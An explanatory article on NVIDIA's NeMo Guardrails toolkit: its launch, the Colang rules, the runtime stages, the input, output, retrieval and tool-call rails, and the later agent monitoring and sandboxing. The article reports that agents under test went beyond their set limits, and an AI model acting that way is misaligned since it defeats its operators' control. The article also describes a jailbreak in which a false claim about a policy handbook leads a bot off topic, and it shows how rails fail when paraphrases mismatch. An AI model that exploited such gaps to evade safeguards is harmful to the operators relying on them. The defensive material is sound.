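# NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails: the 2023 launch and how its programmable rails work

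## What did NVIDIA release in April 2023, and how did it present it to businesses?

On 25 April 2023, the chip company NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for controlling chatbots and other applications that run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to generate replies. A developer writes rules, called guardrails or rails, and a separate program between the user and the model applies them while the application runs. A rail can keep a bot on one subject, check an answer before the user sees it, or limit which software the bot can reach. NVIDIA aimed the toolkit at businesses that wanted to offer customers a chatbot but were worried about what it would tell them. Companies still use it in 2026, though NVIDIA's description of its purpose has changed a good deal.

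### What worried companies in spring 2023

In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than five months old. Businesses were trying LLMs for answering customer questions, summarizing documents and writing code, and much of the trouble they had came from how such applications work. The application combines the user's message with whatever the developer adds to form a prompt, and the model generates a reply. Nothing in this process limits the reply to the company's business, so a customer who asks a shop's assistant about politics may well get an answer about politics.

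LLMs also sometimes present invented information as fact, which engineers call hallucination. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application searches a collection of documents, such as the company's manuals, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. This helps, but the model can still write a sentence that the passages do not support.

Some users also try to jailbreak a bot, which means sending it messages meant to make the model break its rules. By April 2023 people had already tried to get chatbots to write malware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). A misbehaving bot can embarrass its owner or mislead a customer, and it can do more damage if it has access to other programs. Developers were already connecting LLMs to live data, company databases and outside services. According to Fierce Sensors'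 *Nvidia sets up Guardrails to keep Generative AI on track*, Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice president of applied research, told reporters at the launch briefing that such connections made an attractive target for attackers, and that anyone who lets a model carry out actions should watch the requests that reach it.

Other companies were addressing the same problems in different ways. AIwire's *Nvidia’s AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations* reports that Microsoft had capped the number of questions a user could put to its Bing chatbot, and that OpenAI was promoting better training and more data. Kathleen Fisher, a director at the US defence research agency DARPA, had suggested at NVIDIA's conference a month earlier that engineers could build "belts and suspenders" on top of the models to catch errors. NeMo Guardrails is a product of that kind, adding software around the model without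 changing the model itself.

### Rails inside the model and rails around it

This difference is central to *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper that NVIDIA researchers Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) published six months after the launch. They distinguish embedded rails from programmable ones. An embedded rail is a constraint that the model's maker trains into the model, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. For example, an embedded rail makes ChatGPT decline to explain how to build a weapon. Such training requires a large set of rated responses for each constraint, and businesses that use the finished model cannot easily change the result.

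A programmable rail is a rule that the application's developer writes and that a program outside the model applies at run time. Suppose a shoe shop wants its assistant not to discuss a rival's shoes. No model maker will train that into a general-purpose LLM, and the shop probably lacks the money and data to do it alone, but it can write the rule itself. Rebedea and colleagues claim three advantages for such rules: the developer defines them, they do not depend on the underlying LLM, and people can read them and understand their purpose.

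A developer can add an instruction such as "discuss only our own products" to the prompt. Rebedea and colleagues treat this as the most common way of giving an LLM user-defined rails, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. NeMo Guardrails also prompts an LLM to interpret messages and often to judge them, but it adds a program that tracks the conversation and keeps the developer's rules outside the model.

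That program comes from older work on dialogue systems, such as those behind booking assistants and telephone menus. Before LLMs, these systems usually had two parts. One assigned each user message to an intent from a fixed list ("book a ticket", "cancel a booking"), and the other, the dialogue manager, looked up what should happen next and chose a prewritten reply. Google's DialogFlow and the open-source tool Rasa worked roughly this way. Designers had tight control over these systems but had to foresee every intent and every path. Rebedea and colleagues kept the dialogue manager but replaced the fixed lists with an LLM, which writes its own description of the user's message, guided by the developer's examples, and can propose a next step where the developer has written none. In the launch announcement, Cohen called the toolkit the product of several years' research, and he seems to have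 meant this research.

### The release and its three kinds of guardrail

Developers could download a library for the programming language Python from the code-sharing site GitHub, along with documentation and example applications. The library included an interpreter for Colang, the language NVIDIA devised for writing the rules. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use it, alter it and build it into products for sale.

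*Right on Track*, Cohen's launch announcement, sorted the rules a developer could write into three categories. Topical guardrails keep an application away from subjects its owner does not want discussed; for example, they can stop a customer service assistant from answering questions about the weather. Safety guardrails are meant to make answers accurate and appropriate, which Cohen says includes filtering out unwanted language and allowing references only to credible sources. Security guardrails let an application connect only to outside software known to be safe.

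The briefing and the press coverage gave examples of how these rules might work. A topical rule might have a bot decline to discuss competitors' products and steer the customer back to the company's own. Another could have a healthcare bot say that a question is outside healthcare and ask for a different one. SiliconANGLE gave the example of a dentist's bot that will not disclose the receptionist's salary. For security, Cohen described an allow list of APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another). The developer chooses the APIs on the list, and the model can use only those. NVIDIA's technical post for the launch also listed the execution of malicious code as a security risk, and put bias and misinformation under safety.

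These categories describe business concerns rather than how the software works, so they overlap. The clearest example is jailbreaks, which SiliconANGLE lists under security, while NVIDIA's technical post treats attempts to manipulate a bot into inappropriate answers as a safety matter. The overlap hardly matters to a manager deciding whether to approve a chatbot, but a developer who wants to know what the software does will learn more from the research paper, where Rebedea and colleagues instead group the rails by how they operate.

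### The pitch, claim by claim

In his announcement, Cohen promised a toolkit that works with all LLMs, including ChatGPT. At the briefing, he told AIwire more precisely that it worked automatically with whatever LangChain supported. LangChain, an open-source toolkit for connecting LLMs to other software, was spreading very quickly at the time. In October, Rebedea and colleagues claimed only "initial support for several LLM providers". Customers were not tied to one model, which was a selling point in a year when the best model changed every few months. But "works with" meant that the software could call the model, which did not guarantee that the rails would be equally reliable on every model.

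He also wrote that virtually any software developer could use the toolkit without being a machine learning expert, and could create new rules in a few lines of code. SiliconANGLE went further, saying that rules could be written in plain English without advanced coding. That is fair for a topical rule. To keep a bot from discussing the weather, for example, a developer needs little more than a few examples of how customers ask about it and a polite refusal for the bot to give. But if a rule has to look something up or inspect a request to another program, the developer must write the check in Python, so the claim holds better for programmers than for others in the business.

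NVIDIA accompanied its pitch that the toolkit worked with familiar tools with two endorsements. Harrison Chase, who created LangChain, praised the ease of adding guardrails to LangChain applications, and a product manager at Zapier, an automation service with more than two million business users, welcomed NVIDIA's approach. Neither reported having used the toolkit with customers. Building on LangChain was a sensible choice in April 2023, and NVIDIA has since made the integration optional, according to the project's GitHub documentation, *NeMo Guardrails*.

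The toolkit was free and did not require NVIDIA's hardware. Most of the company's software runs only on its own graphics processors, but the program that interprets the rules runs on an ordinary CPU, and any further requirement depends on the LLM that the application calls. NVIDIA was also adding Guardrails to NeMo, its framework for training and adjusting language models on a company's own data. Much of NeMo was free on GitHub too, but businesses could buy the complete package with support as part of NVIDIA AI Enterprise, or use NeMo as a paid cloud service through NVIDIA AI Foundations. The free toolkit may have been a way to draw businesses to these paid products. Cohen said NVIDIA opened the code because AI safety was a problem for the whole community to work on together, and both motives may well have been real.

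The announcement described two users of NeMo, but Cohen did not write that either had used NeMo Guardrails. South Korea's leading mobile operator had built an assistant that had held eight million conversations with customers, and a research team in Sweden had created LLMs to automate text work for hospitals, government and business offices. NeMo Guardrails came out the same day as the announcement, so the eight million earlier conversations are weak evidence for it. For the toolkit itself, Cohen offered only early feedback from developers, which he described to SiliconANGLE as positive.

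Cohen gave two different accounts of how much NVIDIA had achieved. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that it is difficult to use language models "if you're afraid of what they might say", and that "the guardrails system solves that problem". According to Fierce Sensors, however, he said at the press briefing that "we don't think that we've solved any one of these problems", and described the toolkit as a place to collect the best current techniques and replace them as better ones arrived. The two statements are just about consistent if the problem Guardrails solved was managers' nervousness, and the unsolved ones were hallucination, jailbreaks and the rest. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the first statement would have been misled.

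Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA call programmable rails "not a perfect solution" and advise developers to avoid relying on the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety. They recommend combining it with embedded rails, which are trained into the model itself. This advice weighs against reading "works with all LLMs" to mean that a company could make any model safe from outside, however badly it behaves.

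### From chatbots to agents

The launch material was about chatbots, apart from the security category. Over the next three years, the market moved to agents, and so did NVIDIA's marketing. Agents are LLMs that carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools, running code and using other systems.

In January 2025 NVIDIA released three small models for use with Guardrails and presented them as protection for AI agents. One screens for harmful or biased content, one keeps a conversation on approved topics, and one detects jailbreak attempts. The content model was trained on more than 35,000 human-labelled examples. Small models were used partly for speed, since every check delays the user's answer. They also fulfilled a hope that Rebedea and colleagues had expressed in 2023, to add specialised models to a system whose first checks worked only by prompting a general LLM.

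This time NVIDIA could name companies that used Guardrails itself. Amdocs, which makes software for telephone companies, was building it into its amAIz platform. Cerence AI was using it in voice assistants for cars, and the home improvement chain Lowe's was using it in tools that help store staff answer customers' questions. The evidence comes from executives' statements in NVIDIA's own post, which gave no figures on what the rails caught or missed. One of the executives, Nils Schanz of Cerence AI, said the toolkit helped deliver "hallucination-free responses", a much stronger claim than NVIDIA's researchers had ever made for it. By February 2026 NVIDIA was advertising Guardrails as a way to keep "agentic AI applications" safe. It still offered the free code on GitHub, along with a packaged version that included enterprise support.

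Red Hat, the business software company, distributes Guardrails in a product of its own, which is better evidence that the toolkit has lasted. According to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the toolkit comes with OpenShift AI, the company's platform for running models, and customers need no subscription from NVIDIA. They can use it to check an agent's calls to tools as well as the messages in a conversation. They can also submit a piece of text and get back only a verdict, without a reply from an LLM. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, October 2026) shows Red Hat's customers how to put the rails in front of an existing agent without changing the agent's code. Its example is a bank's customer service agent that, without rails, might explain cheque fraud or help somebody bake a chocolate cake. The underlying technology had changed a great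 deal since April 2023, but the cake request is off topic in the same way as the weather question used at the launch.

By then NVIDIA had turned its attention elsewhere. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported that agents under test had gone beyond the limits set for them, in some cases reaching other companies' systems. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, from August, responds by distinguishing behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. "Both are necessary; only one is authoritative", NVIDIA's safety and security teams write, referring to infrastructure controls. They do not say which kind Guardrails is. A rail that asks an LLM whether a message is acceptable seems to be a behavioural control, since it is only as good as that model's judgement.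 A fixed rule that inspects tool calls from outside the agent, as in Red Hat's arrangement, is closer to an infrastructure control. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, from July, still lists guardrails among the parts of a secure agent system, along with identity, permissions and logs.

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform with the backing of more than 100 organisations (Abinaya, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*). The platform combines OpenShell, a program that runs each agent in a sealed-off environment, and Sentry, a monitor on a separate BlueField-4 processor that the agent cannot reach (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA does not name NeMo Guardrails among the components, though a company could presumably still run it in an application on the platform. But OpenShell now restricts agents to approved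 connections, as Cohen said in 2023 that security guardrails would do for applications. A supervisor outside the agent checks outgoing requests against the operator's policy, can let the agent read from a service while blocking it from writing to the same one, and keeps the real passwords hidden from the agent (NVIDIA, *OpenShell*).

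## How does a rule written in Colang change what the chatbot says?

NeMo Guardrails works from outside the model, so a Colang rule can only affect what the runtime sends to the LLM and what the runtime does with the output. The runtime has the LLM paraphrase the user's message in a few words, then checks whether the developer has written a rule for that paraphrase. If so, the rule sets the bot's next step; otherwise, the LLM chooses it.

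### Between the application and the model

An application that uses the toolkit sends the user's message to Guardrails instead of directly to the LLM. A Python developer loads a folder of rules and calls the library's `generate` function where the program used to call the model. NVIDIA also supplies a server that imitates the interface of public LLM services. According to the *Colang Architecture Guide*, some applications can switch to this server by changing only a web address.

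From then on, the runtime controls the model's input. It may call the LLM once or several times per message, and it composes each prompt, with the user's words as only one part. It also keeps a record of the conversation. The Next Platform's *Keeping Large Language Models From Running Off The Rails* quotes Cohen's description of a "contextual dialog engine" that tracks who said what and the current subject. A rule can therefore depend on earlier messages as well as the latest one.

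In 2023 the runtime reached models through LangChain, which already had connectors for OpenAI and other providers. This saved NVIDIA work but made every installation depend on another project's code, and many customers asked NVIDIA to reduce that dependence. NVIDIA made LangChain optional in version 0.22.0, which Gitpedia (2026) dates to 22 May 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the library now has its own client for any service with the same interface as OpenAI's. Models from Anthropic, Cohere and some other providers still go through LangChain, which the developer has to install and switch on.

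### From a closed list to a paraphrase

Older dialogue systems had a closed list of intents, so the classifier had to pick one even for a message that fitted none of them. To add an intent, developers had to edit the hand-written grammar or collect more labelled examples.

In *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Sreedhar and Parisien (2022), two of the researchers behind Guardrails, had an LLM write a short phrase describing what the user wanted. They called the phrase a canonical form, a term borrowed from older work on translating sentences into formal queries. Where a classifier would have the label "transfer_money", their model learned to write "transfer money to bank account". The model can recombine the parts of a phrase, so one that has learned to write "buy flight roundtrip tickets" may write "buy bus roundtrip tickets" when somebody asks about a bus,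 though nobody gave it that label.

To test this, they trained models on requests about flights, restaurants and other subjects, then gave them requests about buses and hotels. Without examples, the largest model correctly identified 79% of the bus requests and 47% of the hotel requests. Ten examples raised its score on buses to 94%. The method needs examples for subjects further from the training data. On commands for smart-home devices, which resembled nothing in that data, the model scored about 2% without examples and 87% with 50.

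The wording of the phrases also greatly affected the scores. When the researchers used "search tickets for flight one way" for flight searches, the models associated "ticket" with flying and labelled bus requests as flight requests. The largest model scored only 21% on buses. Changing the phrase to "search for flights one way" raised its score to the 79% above.

Guardrails adopted the canonical form but not the training. It shows an ordinary LLM some examples in the prompt instead, so these figures support the idea but were not measured on the toolkit itself. Rasa, one of the companies that had built its business on intents, later arrived at a similar division of labour. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a Rasa system in which an LLM translates the conversation into a small formal language and fixed code carries out the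 business logic. It also reports that most of the industry was still using intents then.

### A rule, line by line

Suppose the shoe shop from the previous section wants its assistant to stay out of politics. In Colang 1.0, the version NVIDIA launched, the developer could write:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should I vote for?"
  "Is the government doing a good job?"

define bot decline politics
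  "I can help you find shoes, but I don't discuss politics."

define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot decline politics
```

The line beginning `define user` introduces a kind of user message and gives its canonical form, "ask about politics". The two quoted lines below it are examples of how customers might ask such a question. They show the LLM what the canonical form means, and are not keywords or a complete list.

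`define bot` does the same for the bot's side of the conversation. "Decline politics" is the name of a bot message, and the quoted sentence is its wording. If the developer gives several wordings, the runtime picks one at random.

The flow is the rule itself. Its first line gives it an optional name, "politics". The next line is the condition, a user message with the canonical form "ask about politics". The last line sets what the bot does when that condition is met. As in Python, indentation shows which lines belong together, although NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* recommends two spaces instead of Python's usual four. Mintlify's *Colang 1.0 Examples* reproduces a politics rule of almost the same form from NVIDIA's "hello world" example.

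A flow can also contain an `if` line, which makes the next step depend on stored data, such as whether this is the customer's first visit, or a `when` line, which makes it depend on what the user says next. An `execute` line runs an action, which is Python code outside the Colang file. Rebedea and colleagues describe a bot that sends questions about mathematics and distances to the calculation service WolframAlpha, then has the LLM write an answer from the result. Because Colang files can run Python, NVIDIA warns developers to inspect any file from an untrusted source before loading it.

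### What the runtime does with a message

The runtime is an event loop. It takes in an event, which is a record of something that has happened, checks which flows apply to it, and produces new events in response. Events include the user's message, the LLM's paraphrase of that message, and the result of an action. The loop continues until no flow has another step, and then the runtime waits for the user. Each message normally passes through three stages.

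To write the canonical form of a new message, the runtime first uses vector search to find the developer's examples that are closest in meaning. A small model converts each example into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The runtime converts the new message too and retrieves the five nearest examples. A question about the president can therefore be close to "Is the government doing a good job?" even though the two share almost no words.

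Those five examples go into a prompt, along with general instructions, a sample conversation in Colang and the current conversation. The prompt ends with the user's new message. Every earlier message in the prompt is followed by its canonical form, so the LLM continues the pattern and writes one for the new message. This is few-shot prompting, in which a developer shows a model a few solved examples instead of training it. The LLM sometimes writes the bot's reply as well, but at this stage the runtime keeps only the first line, as NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains.

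The runtime looks for a flow that continues from this canonical form. If it finds one, that flow determines the next step, which may be a bot message or an action. If not, the runtime searches for the five most relevant flows, puts them in a prompt and has the LLM propose a step. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel bot whose developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets. If a user wants a flight, the LLM should propose similar steps.

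The chatbot uses the next step the LLM proposes only when no developer's flow specifies one. NVIDIA wrote the stages themselves in Colang, including the flow that asks the LLM for a next step. That flow applies to every user message, so it would compete with every rule the developer writes. NVIDIA therefore gave it a priority of 0.9, below the default of 1 for a developer's flow.

If the next step is a bot message with prepared wording, the runtime uses that wording exactly. Otherwise, it retrieves similar bot messages as examples, adds passages from the company's documents if there are any, and has the LLM write the reply. The flow that produces this text has a priority of 100, because a bot message always needs text before anything else can happen.

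Rebedea and colleagues also varied the LLM's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. They set it to 0 for the canonical form and the next step, so the model picks the most probable continuation and the same prompt should give much the same result each time. For the reply they used 0.7 or 1, which lets the phrasing vary.

### A question about unemployment

NVIDIA's documentation follows one message through the runtime. The bot in the example answers questions about a jobs report from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a user asks, "how many unemployed people were there in March?" The runtime processes these events:

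| Stage | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `UtteranceUserActionFinished` | The user's question arrives |
| Canonical form | `StartInternalSystemAction`, `InternalSystemActionFinished` | The runtime runs `generate_user_intent`, which calls the LLM |
| | `UserIntent` | The LLM's paraphrase is "ask about headline numbers" |
| Next step | `StartInternalSystemAction`, `InternalSystemActionFinished` | The runtime runs `generate_next_step`, which calls the LLM again |
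| | `BotIntent` | The LLM proposes "response about headline numbers" |
| Reply | `StartInternalSystemAction` | The runtime starts `retrieve_relevant_chunks`, a search of the report |
| | `ContextUpdate`, `InternalSystemActionFinished` | The runtime stores the passage it found, and the search ends |
| | `StartInternalSystemAction`, `InternalSystemActionFinished` | The runtime runs `generate_bot_message`, a third call to the LLM |
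| | `StartUtteranceBotAction` | The bot gives a figure of 8.4 million for March 2021 |
| End | `Listen` | The runtime waits for the next message |

This exchange used no developer-written rules. The LLM wrote the paraphrase, the next step and the answer, and the runtime coordinated the process. Nothing checked the answer. The user had not mentioned a year, and the excerpt NVIDIA prints from the retrieved passage is about people "not in the labor force", a different group from the unemployed. A developer can add a flow that calls a check at this point.

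The choice of paraphrase was also close. NVIDIA's sample prompt for this question contains five examples, three labeled "ask about headline numbers" and two labeled "ask about household survey data". One of the household survey examples asks how many long-term unemployed people the report counted, which is very similar to the user's question. Either label would have worked here, but if the developer had written a fact-checking flow only for household survey data, the label would have determined whether the answer was checked.

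### A question about politics

Now suppose a customer asks the shoe shop's assistant what it thinks of the president. The vector search should retrieve the two political examples from the listing, and with those in the prompt the LLM will probably write "ask about politics". This time a developer's flow continues from that canonical form, so the runtime does not call the LLM to choose the next step. The flow leads to "decline politics", and the bot replies with the wording prepared for it. The runtime calls the LLM only once, to paraphrase the customer's question, so the LLM does not write a reply that could contain a political opinion.

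In August 2023, James Briggs recorded a run much like this one in *NeMo Guardrails: The Missing Manual*, a tutorial for the database company Pinecone. The bot was a shopping assistant, the model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the question was "what do you think of the president?" The bot gave the refusal Briggs had written, word for word. His flow ended with a "bot offer help" step for which he had written no text, so the LLM composed an offer to help with shopping.

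Leaving the wording of a refusal to the LLM is riskier. NVIDIA's *Topical Rails* describes a bot that answers employees' questions about company policy and is not supposed to discuss cooking. With only general instructions in the prompt, it refused a plain request for an apple pie recipe. But when the user claimed that the company's policy included two such recipes and asked for the first, the bot agreed that they were in the handbook and offered to list them. NVIDIA then added a flow for questions about cooking, and the bot refused the same message. However, the flow had no prepared wording, so it determined that the bot would refuse but not what else the bot would say. The LLM wrote the refusal and added that the company does let staff cook in the kitchen, apparently based on what the user had said.

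### When the paraphrase does not match

A flow is fixed code, and the runtime follows it once it applies. But it applies only if the LLM's paraphrase of the user's message matches the flow's first line. Suppose a customer asks the shoe shop's chatbot whether the government was right to tax imported leather. The LLM might paraphrase this as "ask about politics" or as "ask about shoe prices". If it writes the second, the politics flow doesn't run, the LLM proposes the next step itself, and the chatbot may well give an opinion on the tax. The LLM could also paraphrase a request for the boots the president wore last week as "ask about politics", and the chatbot would then refuse to help.

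An old-style classifier could choose the wrong label, but only from those the designer had planned for, whereas an LLM can write a sensible paraphrase, such as "ask for opinion on government", that no rule mentions. Rebedea and colleagues found that some models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, varied their paraphrases more than others even when given examples. For those models, they suggest accepting a canonical form that is close enough in meaning to the developer's, even if the wording differs. The developer then has to choose a similarity threshold loose enough for rules to apply when they should, but strict enough that they don't catch innocent questions.

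The current documentation shows another remedy. The prompt printed there includes a line, missing from the 2023 version, that directs the LLM to choose the intent from a list of the developer's canonical forms. This moves back towards the closed list, though NVIDIA still writes that the bot "is not constrained to use only the pre-defined list". When a user asks the same example bot for the capital of France, the LLM writes "ask general question", a phrase from the sample conversation in the prompt.

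The developer controls much of this. NVIDIA warns that such rules depend strongly on the number and quality of the examples, and the trouble Sreedhar and Parisien had with the word "ticket" suggests that the canonical forms also need careful wording. But the prompt from which the LLM writes its paraphrase includes the user's message, so a message written to mislead the model may also mislead it at this stage. The apple pie request did not, but that is a single case. Tests are needed to find out how often the paraphrases match. Some other rails check every message without requiring a match.

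### Colang 2.0

NVIDIA has since rewritten the language, partly because Colang 1.0 was poorly suited to anything but text chat. It could not run two actions at the same time, for example, or control an animated character's gestures while the character was speaking. Colang 2.0 can do both. It drops the keywords `define` and `execute` and is closer to Python, with imports and a standard library. According to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, developers can also write `...` wherever they want an LLM to fill in part of a script at runtime.

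Colang 2.0 also changes the defaults. In Colang 1.0, every flow is active from the start, and defining a single user message is enough to bring the LLM into the conversation. In Colang 2.0, a flow called `main` starts first, and the developer has to activate the other flows and the LLM's role in continuing the conversation. This makes it easier to see from the script which rules are in force, but a rule has no effect if the developer forgets to activate its flow. Both versions share the same underlying design, in which the runtime looks for patterns in a stream of events.

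Colang 2.0 has been slow to replace Colang 1.0, the language released in 2023. It first appeared in version 0.8 of the toolkit and moved to beta in 0.9, when NVIDIA expected it to become the default in version 0.11, according to the release text on NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*. But in May 2026 NVIDIA still listed Colang 1.0 as the default on the project's GitHub page, and NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* says it will remain the default until Colang 2.0 leaves beta. The guide also warns that the toolkit's library of ready-made rails is not yet fully usable from Colang 2.0, which is a good reason for a company to stay with Colang 1.0.

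## At which points in a conversation can a rail act?

The shoe shop's politics rule acts after the LLM paraphrases the customer's message and before the bot replies. If the paraphrase is wrong, the rule doesn't run. NeMo Guardrails can also run rails when a message arrives, when a document search returns results, when the bot calls outside software and when a reply is ready. Rails at several of these points don't need a paraphrase. NVIDIA now sorts rails by these five points, after trying two other ways of sorting them.

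### From purpose to position

At the launch in April 2023, Cohen grouped rails by purpose into topical, safety and security rails. In October, Rebedea and colleagues grouped them by mechanism instead. Their topical rails were Colang flows that steered the conversation, like the politics rule. Their execution rails were Python actions, and the ones they supplied checked the LLM's input or output. Moderation, fact-checking and hallucination detection were all execution rails. Developers chose when a check ran by writing it into a flow. A flow that opened with `user ...` ran on every user message, and one that opened with `bot ...` ran after every bot message.

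Release 0.6.0, which came out on 13 December 2023, turned the position into a setting. NVIDIA listed "explicit definition of input/output/retrieval rails" among its additions, along with the first version of the Guardrails Library, a collection of ready-made rails. Developers now list these rails in the `rails` section of a file called `config.yml`. For a bot that answers questions from documents, the section might look like this:

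```
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on input
      - self check input
  retrieval:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on retrieval
  output:
    flows:
      - self check facts
      - self check output
```

Each entry is the name of a flow, and all five here come from NVIDIA's library. The other two positions, dialog and execution, need no list. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, any flow that is not an input, output or retrieval rail counts as a dialog or execution rail.

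In the October paper, an execution rail is any check that runs as a Python action, but in the newer system it is a check on an action's input or output. Fact-checking had therefore been reclassified from an execution rail to an output rail by the end of the year.

The launch categories don't correspond one-to-one with positions. Topical rules were mostly dialog rails in 2023. Security applies at execution, where a rail can limit the services a bot uses, and also at input if jailbreaks count as a security matter. Safety applies at input, retrieval and output.

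A single purpose can require rails at several points. Personal data can enter a conversation through the user's message, a retrieved document or the LLM's reply, and the library has a separate masking flow for each. If a company masks only the user's message, its chatbot may still show one employee another's phone number from a retrieved document.

### One request through all five positions

Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions from the employee handbook and can look up leave records. An employee writes, "I'm Dana Reed, dana@example.com. How much parental leave do I get, and how much have I used?"

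Input rails run first, on the text of the message. They can reject the message, which stops all further processing, or alter it, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. Here the masking rail replaces Dana's name and email address with placeholders, so the LLM never receives them. Presidio, an open-source tool added in release 0.6.0, finds the kinds of data the developer chooses to mask. The masking rail should come before any check that sends text to another company's service, or that company will receive the name and email address. Because the name is masked, the assistant needs another way to identify whose leave to look up, such as the employee's login.

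Dialog rails work on the canonical form, which for this message might be "ask about own leave". They are the only rails that can redirect the conversation, because they determine whether the bot runs an action, has the LLM write a reply or uses a prepared one. Here, a flow makes the bot fetch Dana's record and then answer from the handbook. If the developer has defined no user messages, the runtime skips this stage.

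Execution rails apply to the call that fetches the record. They can check the request before the action runs and the result afterward. A developer can use them to enforce the list of approved services that Cohen described at the launch, by stopping any call to a service that isn't on it. NVIDIA originally left most of this work to developers. The *Configuration File Reference* from an earlier version describes input and output validation for each action as a future addition.

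NVIDIA has since built such a check for tool calls, in which the LLM requests a function and supplies the arguments. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* explains that the rail blocks any call to a tool the developer has not declared, such as `delete_database`, and any call whose arguments do not fit the tool's declared format, such as a weather request without a city. The check does not use an LLM, so it blocks a forbidden tool even if a user has talked the model into requesting it. But a request for a colleague's leave record would pass, since the tool is approved and the format is right. To catch that, the developer needs a rule about the content of the arguments. The library now has per-tool checks for this, which can use fixed expressions, text patterns or an LLM's judgement.

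Retrieval rails can alter or reject the passages that the handbook search returns before they enter the prompt. If the search returns the parental leave policy and a memo about a colleague's leave, a retrieval rail can discard the memo so that the LLM cannot repeat it. Retrieval and execution both happen within the dialog stage, so their order depends on the flow.

Output rails run on the finished reply and can reject or alter it. They may act too late if the bot streams its reply, showing the words as the LLM produces them. When a developer turns on streaming for output rails, the toolkit checks the reply in chunks of 200 tokens (words or parts of words). By default, it sends each chunk to the user before checking it. Setting `stream_first` to `False` puts the check first but makes the user wait longer. Output rails also skip the reasoning that some models write before their answer, according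 to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, so any reasoning an application displays is unchecked.

### Moderation as a yes/no question

The library's original safety checks all use an LLM to judge a piece of text. For input moderation, the runtime prompts the LLM to say, yes or no, whether the user's message would make a language model break its moderation policies. A "yes" blocks the message. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, a short flow runs the action that performs this check and stores the result in the variable `$allowed`. If the message is not allowed, the bot refuses, and a `stop` line prevents any further processing.

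In the 2023 design, a user's message had to pass input moderation before it reached the dialogue system, and the bot's reply had to pass output moderation before it reached the user. Output moderation could therefore still stop a jailbreak that got past input moderation if the reply was plainly harmful.

In 2023, the question used to check the bot's replies was "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?", so "yes" meant that the reply was acceptable. NVIDIA has since reversed the question to whether the output is illegal, unethical or harmful, and "yes" now blocks the reply. A developer who copied the 2023 question into a current installation would block harmless replies and let harmful ones through.

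These short questions leave the LLM to decide what a moderation policy is. NVIDIA also offers a longer input prompt with ten grounds for blocking, including abusive language, requests to impersonate someone and attempts to make the bot forget its rules. Some of these grounds are too strict for some applications. Blocking messages that contain code would make a programming assistant useless, and blocking requests for personal information might stop Dana from asking about her own leave. NVIDIA advises developers to treat the prompts as a starting point and to test and adapt them.

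Newer reasoning models may also use up their token allowance on reasoning before they answer "yes" or "no". The rail treats an empty answer as unsafe and blocks the message, so setting the allowance too low will make the bot refuse harmless questions.

### Checking an answer against its evidence

The fact-checking rail is for bots that answer from documents. It prompts an LLM to judge whether the retrieved passages (the evidence) support the bot's reply (the hypothesis). The prompt tells the LLM to use only the evidence and not its own knowledge. Researchers call this an entailment test because it checks whether one text follows from another.

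The current version of the rail turns the verdict into a score from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate). NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a short flow that checks whether the variable `$check_facts` is true. If it is, the flow sets it back to false, runs the action that puts the question to the LLM, and stores the score as `$accuracy`. If the score is below 0.5, the bot gives a refusal instead of the answer, and processing stops.

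The LLM answers only yes or no, so the 0.5 threshold is less precise than it looks. NVIDIA uses a number so that the action works like other fact-checkers, which give graded scores.

Even when `config.yml` lists `self check facts`, the check runs only if another flow sets `$check_facts` to true before the bot replies. In NVIDIA's example, a dialog flow sets it whenever a user asks about a report. This avoids an LLM call on small talk, but it makes the output rail depend on a dialog rail, which in turn depends on the LLM's paraphrase of the user's message. As with the unemployment question, a wrong paraphrase can leave the answer unchecked. A developer can avoid this dependence with a flow that opens with `user ...` and turns on the check for every message.

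The test compares the answer only with the retrieved passages. If the search returns last year's leave policy, an answer that repeats last year's allowance should pass even though it is wrong, because the passages fully support it.

### Comparing repeated answers

When there are no documents to check against, the hallucination rail compares several answers to the same question. This variation on a published method, SelfCheckGPT, relies on the fact that invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. For example, a model should give the same founding year for a company each time if it learned the year in training, but may otherwise give several different years.

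In the version that Rebedea and colleagues describe, the runtime collects several answers to one prompt at a temperature of 1 so that they vary. It joins all but one into a single text and asks an LLM, at temperature 0, whether the remaining answer agrees with that text. By default, the current version generates two extra answers and compares the bot's original reply with them. Because the rail only checks whether the answers agree, a model that gives the same false date every time would pass.

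The developer decides what happens after a failed test. In the 2023 example, the bot still gave its answer but added a warning that it might be wrong. The example did this only for questions about people, on which GPT models were prone to invent things. Developers can still choose the warning, or have the bot withdraw the answer and say it doesn't know. Like the fact-checking rail, this one needs a flow to turn it on.

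### Specialised models take over some of the checks

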